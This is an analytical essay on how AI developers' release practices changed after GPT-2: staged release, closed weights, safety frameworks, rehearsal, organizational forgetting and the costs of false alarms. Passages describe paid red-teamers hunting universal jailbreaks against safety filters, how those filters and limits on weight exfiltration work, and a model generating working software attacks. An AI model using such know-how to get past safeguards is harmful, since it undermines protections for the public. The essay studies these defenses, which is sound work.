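OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next language model, GPT-3, which it finished in 2020. It has never published the model's weights. According to Shevlane, the research team planned to delay the paper, emphasize the model's weaknesses in it and keep the model private. The company then decided to sell access through a hosted service, which also let it cut off customers who misused the model.

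Shevlane attributes the service to commercial incentives and describes control over misuse as something that came with it. Shevlane guesses that OpenAI would have withheld GPT-3 for a long time even without a product. The move to selling access makes later evidence much harder to interpret. In 2019, a laboratory that withheld its weights gave up attention and scientific credit. Once companies could sell access, withholding the weights became the profitable choice as well as the cautious one, so outsiders could no longer see that a company was giving something up to be cautious.

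Staged release continued, but companies now let in users gradually instead of publishing successively larger models. OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group in April 2022 and admitted others from a waiting list. It removed the list in late September, about five weeks after Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI credited better safety filters, but competition would explain the timing equally well. Google had kept Meena and its successor, LaMDA, from general use for years. It opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This is the clearest case of a company holding back for stated safety reasons, losing its lead as a result, and then releasing under competitive pressure.

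Meanwhile, other developers were publishing weights. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan* describes the change in 2022, when Meta released OPT, a language model the size of GPT-3, and Google published the weights of one with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meta gave the largest OPT model only to researchers who applied. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to everyone, although the weights had already leaked. Its license forbids a list of harmful uses, but the company could not take the model back from anyone who ignored the terms.

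Researchers objected to some uses of open models. In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained one on posts from 4chan, a forum known for racist abuse, and had it write thousands of new posts there. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning this, and Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model. The signatories mostly objected to what Kilcher had done, and few people had objected when the original model's developers published its weights.

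Meta tried restricted access again in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It approved researchers one at a time, much as Zellers had done with Grover. Within about a week, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Two US senators wrote to Meta complaining that it seemed not to have properly assessed the risks before the release. In July, Meta gave up on restricting access and released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses, but it also published a description of the model's safety testing.

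### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, in which they set out when they would hold back a model. Each company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and which safeguards a model with those capabilities must have before release. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish a framework and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

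These frameworks are much more specific than OpenAI's 2019 request that laboratories think about misuse. GPT-2's release plausibly influenced at least one of them, because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked on it before they helped found Anthropic. But the frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks that nobody attributed to GPT-2, and the companies that wrote them had newer reasons to worry, including GPT-4's abilities.

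The norm could survive competition only if developers promised to stop regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic had made such commitments but dropped them in February 2026. Critics cited that decision in a statement covered by The Next Web in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic still holds back at times. It restricted access to Mythos that year and delayed training its next model in November. But it now decides case by case, so competitors have less reason to count on its restraint.

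### Other explanations for closed models

Besides caution, companies have at least three reasons to keep weights secret: they want to sell access, and they fear embarrassment and lawsuits. If nine out of ten companies would withhold their weights for commercial reasons alone, a norm of caution could have changed only the tenth company's decision. Counting closed models therefore provides almost no evidence of GPT-2's influence. Better evidence comes from cases in which caution and the other motives would lead to different decisions.

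One test is whether a company withholds its riskier models and publishes the rest. In October 2019, Google published the weights of T5, a model with 11 billion parameters for tasks such as translation and answering questions. Three months later it withheld Meena, which was less than a quarter of T5's size but could hold an open-ended conversation. A company that only wanted to protect its most expensive work would have been more likely to withhold T5. This is fairly good evidence that Google cared about risk, but weak evidence that it did so because of GPT-2.

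What a company keeps secret also suggests its motive. A company worried about misuse has most reason to withhold the weights, one worried about competitors will also hide its training methods, and one worried about lawsuits would mainly limit what it discloses about its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Meta listed the sources of LLaMA's training text but described Llama 2's only in general terms, even as it made the weights more widely available. Legal risk explains that combination better than fear of misuse does.

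Fear of bad press is harder to separate from a norm, because people often follow norms to avoid disapproval. Cameron claimed that OpenAI had changed how journalists covered AI by talking so loudly about its dangers, and that other companies now had to take that coverage into account. If so, some of the fear was due to GPT-2's influence. But Microsoft also had its own reason to fear bad press. In 2016, users had taught its chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and the company had to withdraw it and apologize.

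Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI influenced other developers. Records showing that the people who decided on Meena or Turing-NLG discussed GPT-2 at the time would support that influence, while plans from before February 2019 to keep such models closed would count heavily against it. Interviews with those people would also help, though memories are less reliable after so many years. Among the public statements from 2019, those by Hugging Face and AI21 most directly link a decision to withhold a model to OpenAI's example. Both companies expected the wait to be temporary.

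Developers that would profit from publishing also provide useful evidence. Hugging Face was one in 2019. OpenAI became another in August 2025, when it wanted to compete with free models and released gpt-oss, its first language model with public weights since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. They then released the weights of both sizes on the same day.

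### What is left of the 2019 norm

Leading developers now normally assess the potential for misuse before release, and the law partly requires this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company may now publish an assessment only because the law requires it, so publication is weak evidence that the company believes in the norm. The laws leave most decisions about publishing weights to the developer.

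Delaying the release of open weights did not become normal across the field. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December 2026, the best model with public weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models. If a closed developer withholds its weights today, people may be able to download a similar model in about the time the Grover team took to finish its own version of GPT-2.

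To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model was still far better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights twelve days after launching the model.

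## Judging by preparation: what a rehearsal can teach

OpenAI could have benefited from the GPT-2 release as a rehearsal, a chance to practice while little was at stake, even if no other developer had noticed it. If OpenAI had run the staged release in secret, on a model it never announced, it could not have set a norm, but its staff might still have learned how to assess a risky model or how long it takes to agree on a contract with a university.

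The value of such practice can be written as a product:

*Rehearsal value = chance that the lesson lasts until someone needs it × chance that it fits the later case × chance that the organization would not have learned it in time anyway × harm avoided by knowing it*

Any one of these factors can bring the value close to zero. The people who learned the lesson may leave, the dangerous model may be very different from the harmless one, or the organization may have been about to learn the same thing anyway.

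### What GPT-2 gave OpenAI practice in

The release gave OpenAI's staff practice in assessing the risk of misuse before publication, watching for misuse afterwards, sharing models under contract, talking to rival laboratories and deciding when to continue the release.

In February 2019, OpenAI had a list of imagined misuses of GPT-2. By November, it had studied who was likely to misuse the model and how, and had found the limits of this method. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult, and that developers urgently needed "principled decision-making frameworks". They did not know how to compare the risks of two models with different strengths. For example, Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2's broader training could make it easier to misuse in other ways.

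OpenAI's staff learned from monitoring that the least skilled misusers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. If they found misuse, they planned to alert the people affected and agree on a response with them, though they considered it an open question whom to alert and when. They found no clear case, so they never had to try the plan.

OpenAI learned from sharing its GPT-2 models that negotiating each agreement separately would not work for a large number of partners. It suggested vetting a research group once and then giving it several models on the same terms, as geneticists do with some genome data. OpenAI found it harder to talk to groups that had replicated GPT-2, because those conversations required people to speak candidly about proprietary systems. It was also often unclear whom to contact at another organization, or what procedure to follow when discussing unreleased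 research.

OpenAI's staff got the least realistic practice in the release decision itself. After each stage OpenAI considered whether to release the next model, and each time it decided to. In August it named findings that could change its plans, but none appeared. Its staff therefore never practiced refusing a release, withdrawing a model from people who were using it, or continuing to withhold one while customers waited. Nothing went badly wrong in this rehearsal, from which OpenAI concluded, according to MIT Technology Review, that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating.

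### The 2025 dispute

In early 2025, OpenAI gave a new explanation for its caution with GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, to arrive in one leap. In a world of sudden leaps, it reasoned, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and a company would learn about safety by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". By 2025, OpenAI saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

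OpenAI argued that if AI progress is continuous, releasing a system is part of making AI safe, because the company learns from each system how to make the next one safe. In this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches how people use it, improves the safeguards and then releases a stronger one.

thezvi quotes a version of the passage in which the belief in a sudden leap "leads to" disproportionate caution, but in the version on OpenAI's website, "safety lessons come from" that caution. OpenAI probably edited the sentence. The difference matters here because only the website version presents the caution as a source of lessons.

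Nolan reported that Brundage objected publicly, writing that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage said none of this had rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

Brundage also worried about the future, because the passage seemed to set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and the company acts on them only given "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers." He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

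In an interview with 80,000 Hours on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, Brundage said that people exaggerated the distinction between short-term and long-term AI risks, partly because they were overconfident that AI would be no big deal "until it suddenly is a huge deal". Brundage thought the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". So one of the people behind the release decision was already rejecting the view that OpenAI later gave as its basis.

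But the remark was about how researchers divide up AI policy, and it does not show what OpenAI's executives or technical staff believed. The 2019 documents still support Brundage. In the February announcement, which Shevlane quotes, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a possible early sign of concerns "which we expect may grow over time". Someone who expects gradual change would put it this way. Neither that announcement nor the November report bases the decision on a sudden leap to AGI.

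Brundage's claim of complete consistency goes too far, however. OpenAI had not announced a staged release in February 2019. Under iterative deployment as OpenAI later practiced it, the public uses a strong system through a service that the company can monitor and change. The GPT-2 release was an early case of learning between releases, but OpenAI lacked most of the means to do it. People downloaded the weaker models, and OpenAI could not monitor or change them after that.

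The worry about the burden of proof also applies to only part of what OpenAI wrote. On the same page, the company said that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize". Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be justifying future actions that might not fit its past safety standards. Nolan also noted that OpenAI had not mentioned staged deployment. OpenAI did write that it might limit a risky system to trusted users or a constrained setting, which is similar to staged deployment.

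### Whether practice is worth more if progress is sudden

In a 2023 statement on AGI, OpenAI favored a gradual transition because people could then work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". It also hoped to avoid situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. These are reasons to rehearse even when progress is gradual, so they do not support OpenAI's 2025 argument, which links cautious practice to a belief in sudden progress.

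If progress is sudden, a company has few ways to learn other than rehearsal, and it may be unable to correct mistakes with the decisive system. But that system will not much resemble the ones the company practiced on, so many of the lessons will not apply. If progress is gradual, the lessons are more likely to apply, but the company would probably learn many of them anyway by running its products.

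Invented numbers show how close a rehearsal's value can be under sudden and gradual progress. Suppose a lesson has a 50 percent chance of lasting, and knowing it would avoid $1 billion of harm. With sudden progress, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the lesson fits the later case and a 90 percent chance that the company would not have learned it otherwise. The rehearsal is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $1 billion, or $45 million. With gradual progress, suppose those chances are 60 percent and 10 percent. The rehearsal is then worth $30 million. If the chance of not learning the lesson otherwise is 20 percent instead of 10, the rehearsal is worth $60 million, more than with sudden progress.

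Lessons about how to make decisions are more likely to carry over to later models than technical ones. A detector trained on GPT-2's text is of little use against a very different model, but knowing who has the authority to stop a release, or how to give outside experts quick access, could be useful with almost any model. A company that expects sudden change should therefore spend more of its rehearsal on decisions than on technical defenses.

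"Continuous" can also mislead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* points out that forecasters use the word for progress that follows the existing trend, which may be very fast. OpenAI expected AI to change the world more than the centuries since 1500 had, starting within a few years. At that speed, a company might not have time to learn from one system before it has to decide about the next. Trager similarly told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems often and changes little between them, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from earlier ones.

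thezvi accepts iterative deployment for now but thinks it is only a good idea if a company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". By that test GPT-2 was half a rehearsal, since OpenAI looked for reasons to stop but never had to act on one.

### When drills work

Research on emergency training shows that practice can improve real outcomes. In one of the clearest cases, staff at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, practiced freeing babies whose shoulders had become stuck during birth. Draycott and colleagues (2008), in *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training*, compared births before and after the hospital made the training compulsory. The share of babies injured in such emergencies fell from 9.3 percent (30 of 324) to 2.3 percent (6 of 262).

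That was a comparison over time at one hospital, so other improvements may have contributed. Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) later ran a randomized trial of a broader training program, developed by the same Bristol group, in 12 Scottish maternity units. The units started the training at different times, and the trial found no clear reduction in the share of full-term babies born in poor condition. A drill that works where enthusiastic staff designed it may do much less elsewhere.

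Practice can also fail because people may not recognize a real emergency that doesn't look like the drill. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure. The pilots responded quickly and in much the same way when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but their responses were slower and varied much more when it came unexpectedly.

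Both findings are relevant to the GPT-2 release, although running an AI company is very different from delivering a baby or flying a plane. The midwives practiced a maneuver they would need again in almost the same form, but OpenAI practiced on a model that people downloaded, and most of its later decisions concerned models it ran itself. OpenAI also chose its own timetable in 2019. A colleague posing as a malicious user, or a leak partway through the schedule, would have been closer to the surprise the pilots faced.

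### What carried over to GPT-3

OpenAI opened its hosted service for GPT-3 in June 2020, seven months after publishing the last GPT-2 model. The company repeated several habits from 2019, starting with a small group of users, watching for misuse and admitting more people as its confidence grew. It could now do this far more effectively. Of the new release methods Shevlane studied, this one gave the laboratory the most responsibility for the social effects of its model. But OpenAI's commercial motives might have led it to set up a similar service even without its experience with GPT-2.

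OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the best record of what the company learned. Two of its eight authors, Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, had also worked on the GPT-2 report. The 2022 paper includes one clear case in which a lesson from 2019 carried over badly.

In 2019 OpenAI worried most about machine-written news and propaganda. When it opened GPT-3 to customers, it aimed its rules and monitoring at the misuses it expected, such as misleading political content. It limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running past influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. After a trial with longer outputs, OpenAI found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater danger.

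Meanwhile, OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some advertised dubious medical products, and others acted out racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of these misuses, and it had expected others to be rarer. It was slow to handle some cases because it had no clear policy on them. It also admitted that it had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project. The GPT-2 researchers had already warned that language models reproduce the biases of their training text.

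The rehearsal gave OpenAI a useful routine and a misleading idea of the misuse it would face. People who train for one emergency tend to look for it, as the pilots did. But the routine also helped correct that idea, because staff who were watching for misuse could see that it differed from what they had expected.

The 2022 account, whose first author was Brundage, also gives some support to OpenAI's side of the later dispute. It says that deploying powerful systems had taught the company "far more than would have been possible through research alone". If so, OpenAI would have learned much of what it did about misuse after 2020 even without GPT-2. The 2019 practice was probably most useful in the first months of the service, before OpenAI had much experience to learn from.

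### From GPT-3 to safety frameworks

The GPT-2 report had called for a principled way to make release decisions, and OpenAI's framework of December 2023 provided one, at least in form. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI set up a team to test for catastrophic risks and an advisory group to oversee safety decisions, and it limited the development and release of models based on their level of risk. OpenAI had chosen its considerations as it went along in 2019, but now it had categories, thresholds and named people responsible for applying them.

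The resemblance does not prove that the framework grew out of the GPT-2 process. By 2023 OpenAI had run GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and each gave it more recent reasons to want such rules. Internal drafts citing the GPT-2 process would be good evidence of a connection.

For more than a year, using the framework was also a kind of rehearsal. OpenAI's staff tested models and applied thresholds, but no release yet depended on safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI explained in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, because even without safeguards they had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology.

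### How organizations forget

More than six years passed between the GPT-2 announcement and the first release of that kind. Economists have measured how much organizations retain from experience over such periods, mostly in manufacturing, where they can count the labor hours each product takes.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated that an American shipyard building Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War kept only about 75 percent of its accumulated knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3 percent would remain after a year without production. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) went back to original records and found much slower forgetting. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated that Lockheed kept about 96 percent of its knowledge of building the L-1011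 airliner each month, or 61 percent a year.

If OpenAI lost experience at these rates, it would have kept 75 percent of what it gained from GPT-2 over the seven months before the GPT-3 service at the airliner rate, or 13 percent at the shipyard rate. After 77 months without practice, from February 2019 to July 2025, even the airliner rate would leave about 4 percent. These figures are probably too low, because knowledge about release decisions is easier to write down than skill at riveting, and OpenAI published much of what it had learned. But they suggest that GPT-2 could have helped with the decisions of 2025 only if people kept using its lessons in between.

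Staff departures are a major cause of organizational forgetting. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used records of ambulance crews in Mississippi to compare the effect of departures with that of individual skill loss. Crews got worse because paramedics lost skills they had not used recently and because experienced colleagues left, but departures had about twice the effect.

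OpenAI lost most of the people who knew the GPT-2 process best. Solaiman and colleagues listed Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell first, in order of contribution. Clark and Askell went to Anthropic, which Clark helped found in 2021. Solaiman moved to Hugging Face and wrote the 2023 survey of release methods there. Brundage stayed until 2024. According to Nolan, a former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that year that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

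Under the preparation standard, the departure of Anthropic's founders is a loss for OpenAI but may be a gain for Anthropic. The shipyard study supports both points. Yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, apparently because they had learned from earlier ones. Once they were building ships, they no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned. Anthropic's founders could likewise take their experience of GPT-2 with them, but after 2021 they had to rely on their own practice and whatever OpenAI chose to publish.

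People can also draw different lessons from the same experience. Brundage regards GPT-2 as an early success for gradual release, while Clark remembers it mainly as a warning against confident predictions of harm, so a company that hired both would gain their disagreement as well as their skill.

The 2025 dispute may be an example of forgetting. After most of the people who had planned the GPT-2 release were gone, OpenAI published an explanation of it that its own 2019 documents do not support. The company may also have remembered the real reason and preferred a version that made fast releases look wiser, as Brundage seemed to suspect. Either way, a new employee who relied on OpenAI's website would learn the wrong reason for the caution. thezvi wrote that people who conclude that OpenAI looked silly "without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake" will be in serious trouble later.

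### Anthropic's early use of stronger safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, partly to practice using them. These safeguards, the third level in Anthropic's safety framework, were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was that capable, but it could not rule it out.

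Anthropic had planned this before it had test results for the new model. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company made the decision after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wanted to be ready to apply the safeguards before they might be required, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to refine them. In its announcement, Anthropic described this as "developing, testing, and refining these protections before we needed them".

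The closest thing to a drill came before the launch, when Anthropic put its new filters around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not require them, and paid outside researchers to break through. The filters are language models that read a user's messages and the model's answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of dangerous information. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past all the safeguards. They and other testers found a small number that might have worked, and Anthropic found ways to stop them. Anthropic also learned how to make the filters block fewer harmless requests, though it expected them to still block some.

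After the launch, Anthropic's staff practiced the rest of the routine with real users. They searched past conversations for attacks that the filters had missed. When they found a new jailbreak, they aimed to fix it within days or weeks by generating many similar attacks and training the filter on them. Organizations with a legitimate need, such as some biology research, could apply for an exemption from certain filters, which required Anthropic to check who they were and how they protected their systems. Solaiman and colleagues had proposed a similar system in 2019, in which each partner would be vetted once.

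The other half of the exercise was protecting the model's weights from theft. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold them. Weights are very large files, so this limit slows theft. If a model took up one terabyte and data could leave at only one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice. To set such limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems in normal use, and this improved its ability to detect intruders in general. People might miss this kind of lesson if they only write a plan without carrying it out.

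Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 did not need them. If the model was in fact dangerous, the safeguards provided protection as well as practice, a second justification that GPT-2's defenders could not offer with much confidence. Anthropic applied the same standard to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so the safeguards soon became a normal part of its releases.

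### OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent

Two months after Anthropic, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which under its framework means that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence of this and was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without such safeguards.

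The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the system ten very hard biology questions that required extensive literature searches. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged one and a half. It did no better than o3 on a set of difficult virology questions. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

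OpenAI justified the precaution on the grounds that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. It did not describe the precaution as practice. This reasoning is almost the reverse of its reasoning in November 2019, when it treated a small increase in credibility as a reason to release the full GPT-2. OpenAI had apparently learned to consider small improvements together, but it did not say how, and the lesson could have come from years of testing models as easily as from GPT-2.

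The precaution still gave OpenAI's staff much to practice. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then checked whether an answer was too dangerous to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 84 percent of the dangerous ones, and about 35 percent of those it flagged were harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. It also set up procedures for banning users, repairing safeguards quickly and paying researchers who found universal jailbreaks, and it was building a program to give vetted scientists a less restricted version.

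The table compares what the three episodes exercised.

| Task | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing danger | Studies of credibility, detection and likely misusers | Tests of weapons-related skills; outside experts | Tests of biological skills; outside experts |
| Watching for misuse | Public forums | The company's own service | The company's own service |
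| Special access | Four research partners | Vetted organizations, exempt from some filters | Program for vetted scientists, in preparation |
| Repairing safeguards after release | Impossible for downloaded models | Retraining filters against new attacks | Patching filters and retraining the model |
| Refusing a release | Not practiced | Not practiced | Not practiced |

Outside assessments were favorable. ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent* said that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that the company's claim of safety now depended on them. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. That decision also partly answered Brundage, who had feared four months earlier that OpenAI would demand overwhelming evidence before acting.

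OpenAI has since repeated the routine. It gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, and by August 2026 it was treating its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity as well as biology. The UK's AI Security Institute began attacking the biological safeguards in May 2025 to find their weaknesses, in an ongoing collaboration that covered both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in an account of that work that its protections for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, incorporate lessons from the biological safeguards. This is direct testimony that practice against one danger helped with another, which is more than anyone has published about GPT-2. But it is the company's own judgment, and OpenAI gave no measure of how much the earlier work helped.

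All three episodes ended in a release, so nobody involved had to practice giving up a product out of caution. Anthropic got some of that practice in 2026, when it restricted access to Mythos.

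## What caution costs when the danger does not appear

If a developer withholds a model that proves harmless, the public goes without a useful tool for a while and the developer has wasted staff time. Other harms are harder to measure in dollars. People may take the next warning less seriously, rivals may try to prove the developer wrong, outside researchers cannot study the model, and anyone who believed the warning may feel misled. Critics have accused OpenAI of causing all four with GPT-2.

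### False alarms and the next warning

The evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore real ones is mixed. Much of it comes from tornado warnings in the United States. The National Weather Service issues each warning for a specific area and period, then checks whether a tornado touched down there in that time. About three in four warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Simmons and Sutter estimated that a national fall in false alarms over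 the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behavior from the casualties. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) instead surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area and asked what they had done. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to look for information, protect their property or take shelter. But although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false, nearly 65 percent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. It is unclear how false alarms could discourage people who hardly notice them, and the researchers urged "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

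A larger study found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states. On average, respondents' counties had a false-alarm rate of almost 90 percent for tornado warnings, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Neither the county's false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

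LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the cry-wolf effect in a laboratory. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a moderate cry-wolf effect. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference. When the forecast included a probability, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

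The effect can be much stronger in a single place. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation siren repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but found that "nobody's coming up".

A forecaster can be right to issue warnings even if most of them prove false. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if the danger is real. The precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 5 percent. A forecaster who gives 20 warnings of dangers that each have a 6 percent chance should expect about 19 false alarms. If people heed all 20, the precautions cost $20 million and prevent an expected $24 million of losses, so the public can expect to gain $4 million.

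Suppose those false alarms make people 20 percentage points less likely to heed later warnings, when the chance of danger is 50 percent. Heeding one of these later warnings is worth $9 million on average, so the lost trust costs $1.8 million per warning. After three of them, the public has lost more than it gained from the first 20 warnings. Whether a precaution against an unlikely danger is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much a false alarm reduces trust, and the tornado studies disagree about that.

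Tornado warnings are also an imperfect guide to AI. OpenAI gave no date by which it expected people to misuse GPT-2, so nobody could check its warning the way the weather service checks its own. Clark later found that the misuses had happened, but mostly with much better models. The weather service counts a warning as a false alarm if the tornado arrives outside the stated period, and by that rule OpenAI's warning was a false alarm. People in tornado country also hear many warnings, from forecasters who don't profit from them. Public warnings about a particular AI model were rare in 2019, so one false alarm made up much of the record. The companies that issue such warnings also profit when people think their models are powerful. Both differences suggest that a false alarm could do more damage in AI than in weather forecasting.

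### GPT-2 as an argument against later warnings

People cite GPT-2 to dismiss new warnings. OpenAI came close to this in 2025, when it used its 2019 caution as an example of an approach it had outgrown. A much blunter case came in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos to paying customers with added safeguards, about two months after restricting access to it.

The AI critic Gary Marcus took this as proof that the warning had been a publicity campaign. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that some of the people named on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later went to Anthropic. He described their approach as "Scare, hype, release" and wrote that they had been running "literally the same play for seven years".

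The order of events does not prove this, because a sincere staged release also begins with a warning and ends with a release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic had said from the start that it would refine its safeguards on a less dangerous model and then make models like Mythos broadly available. The evidence for the two warnings was also very different. OpenAI had mainly offered samples of GPT-2's writing and a list of imagined misuses. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos also produced 181 working attacks on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Anthropic model had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

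Outsiders could check some of this. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos was the only model to have completed all 32 steps. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The reaction to Mythos suggests that GPT-2 did little to stop influential people from listening to such warnings. Marcus complained that the world had panicked, that there had been hushed meetings in Washington, and that "so many folks ate it all up." Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic's program for using the model to find and fix flaws. The GPT-2 case gave skeptics a ready comparison, but there is no sign that it kept the people who most needed to act from acting. Nobody has measured how many others discounted the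 warning because of it.

### Whether withholding provoked replication

Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, and the fact that the secrecy attracted Leahy supports this. But publishing a model does not stop others from replicating it. Google had published BERT in full, and in 2019 Facebook researchers still replicated it, improved it and released the result as RoBERTa.

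Other groups were also close to building something like GPT-2. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, called the model a "science-as-usual step forward" in TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019). He thought any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced it within a month or two. His timing was too optimistic, since the first comparable model took almost four months even with OpenAI's paper to work from. But if he was roughly right about how many laboratories could build such a model, we don't need resentment to explain why a few of them did.

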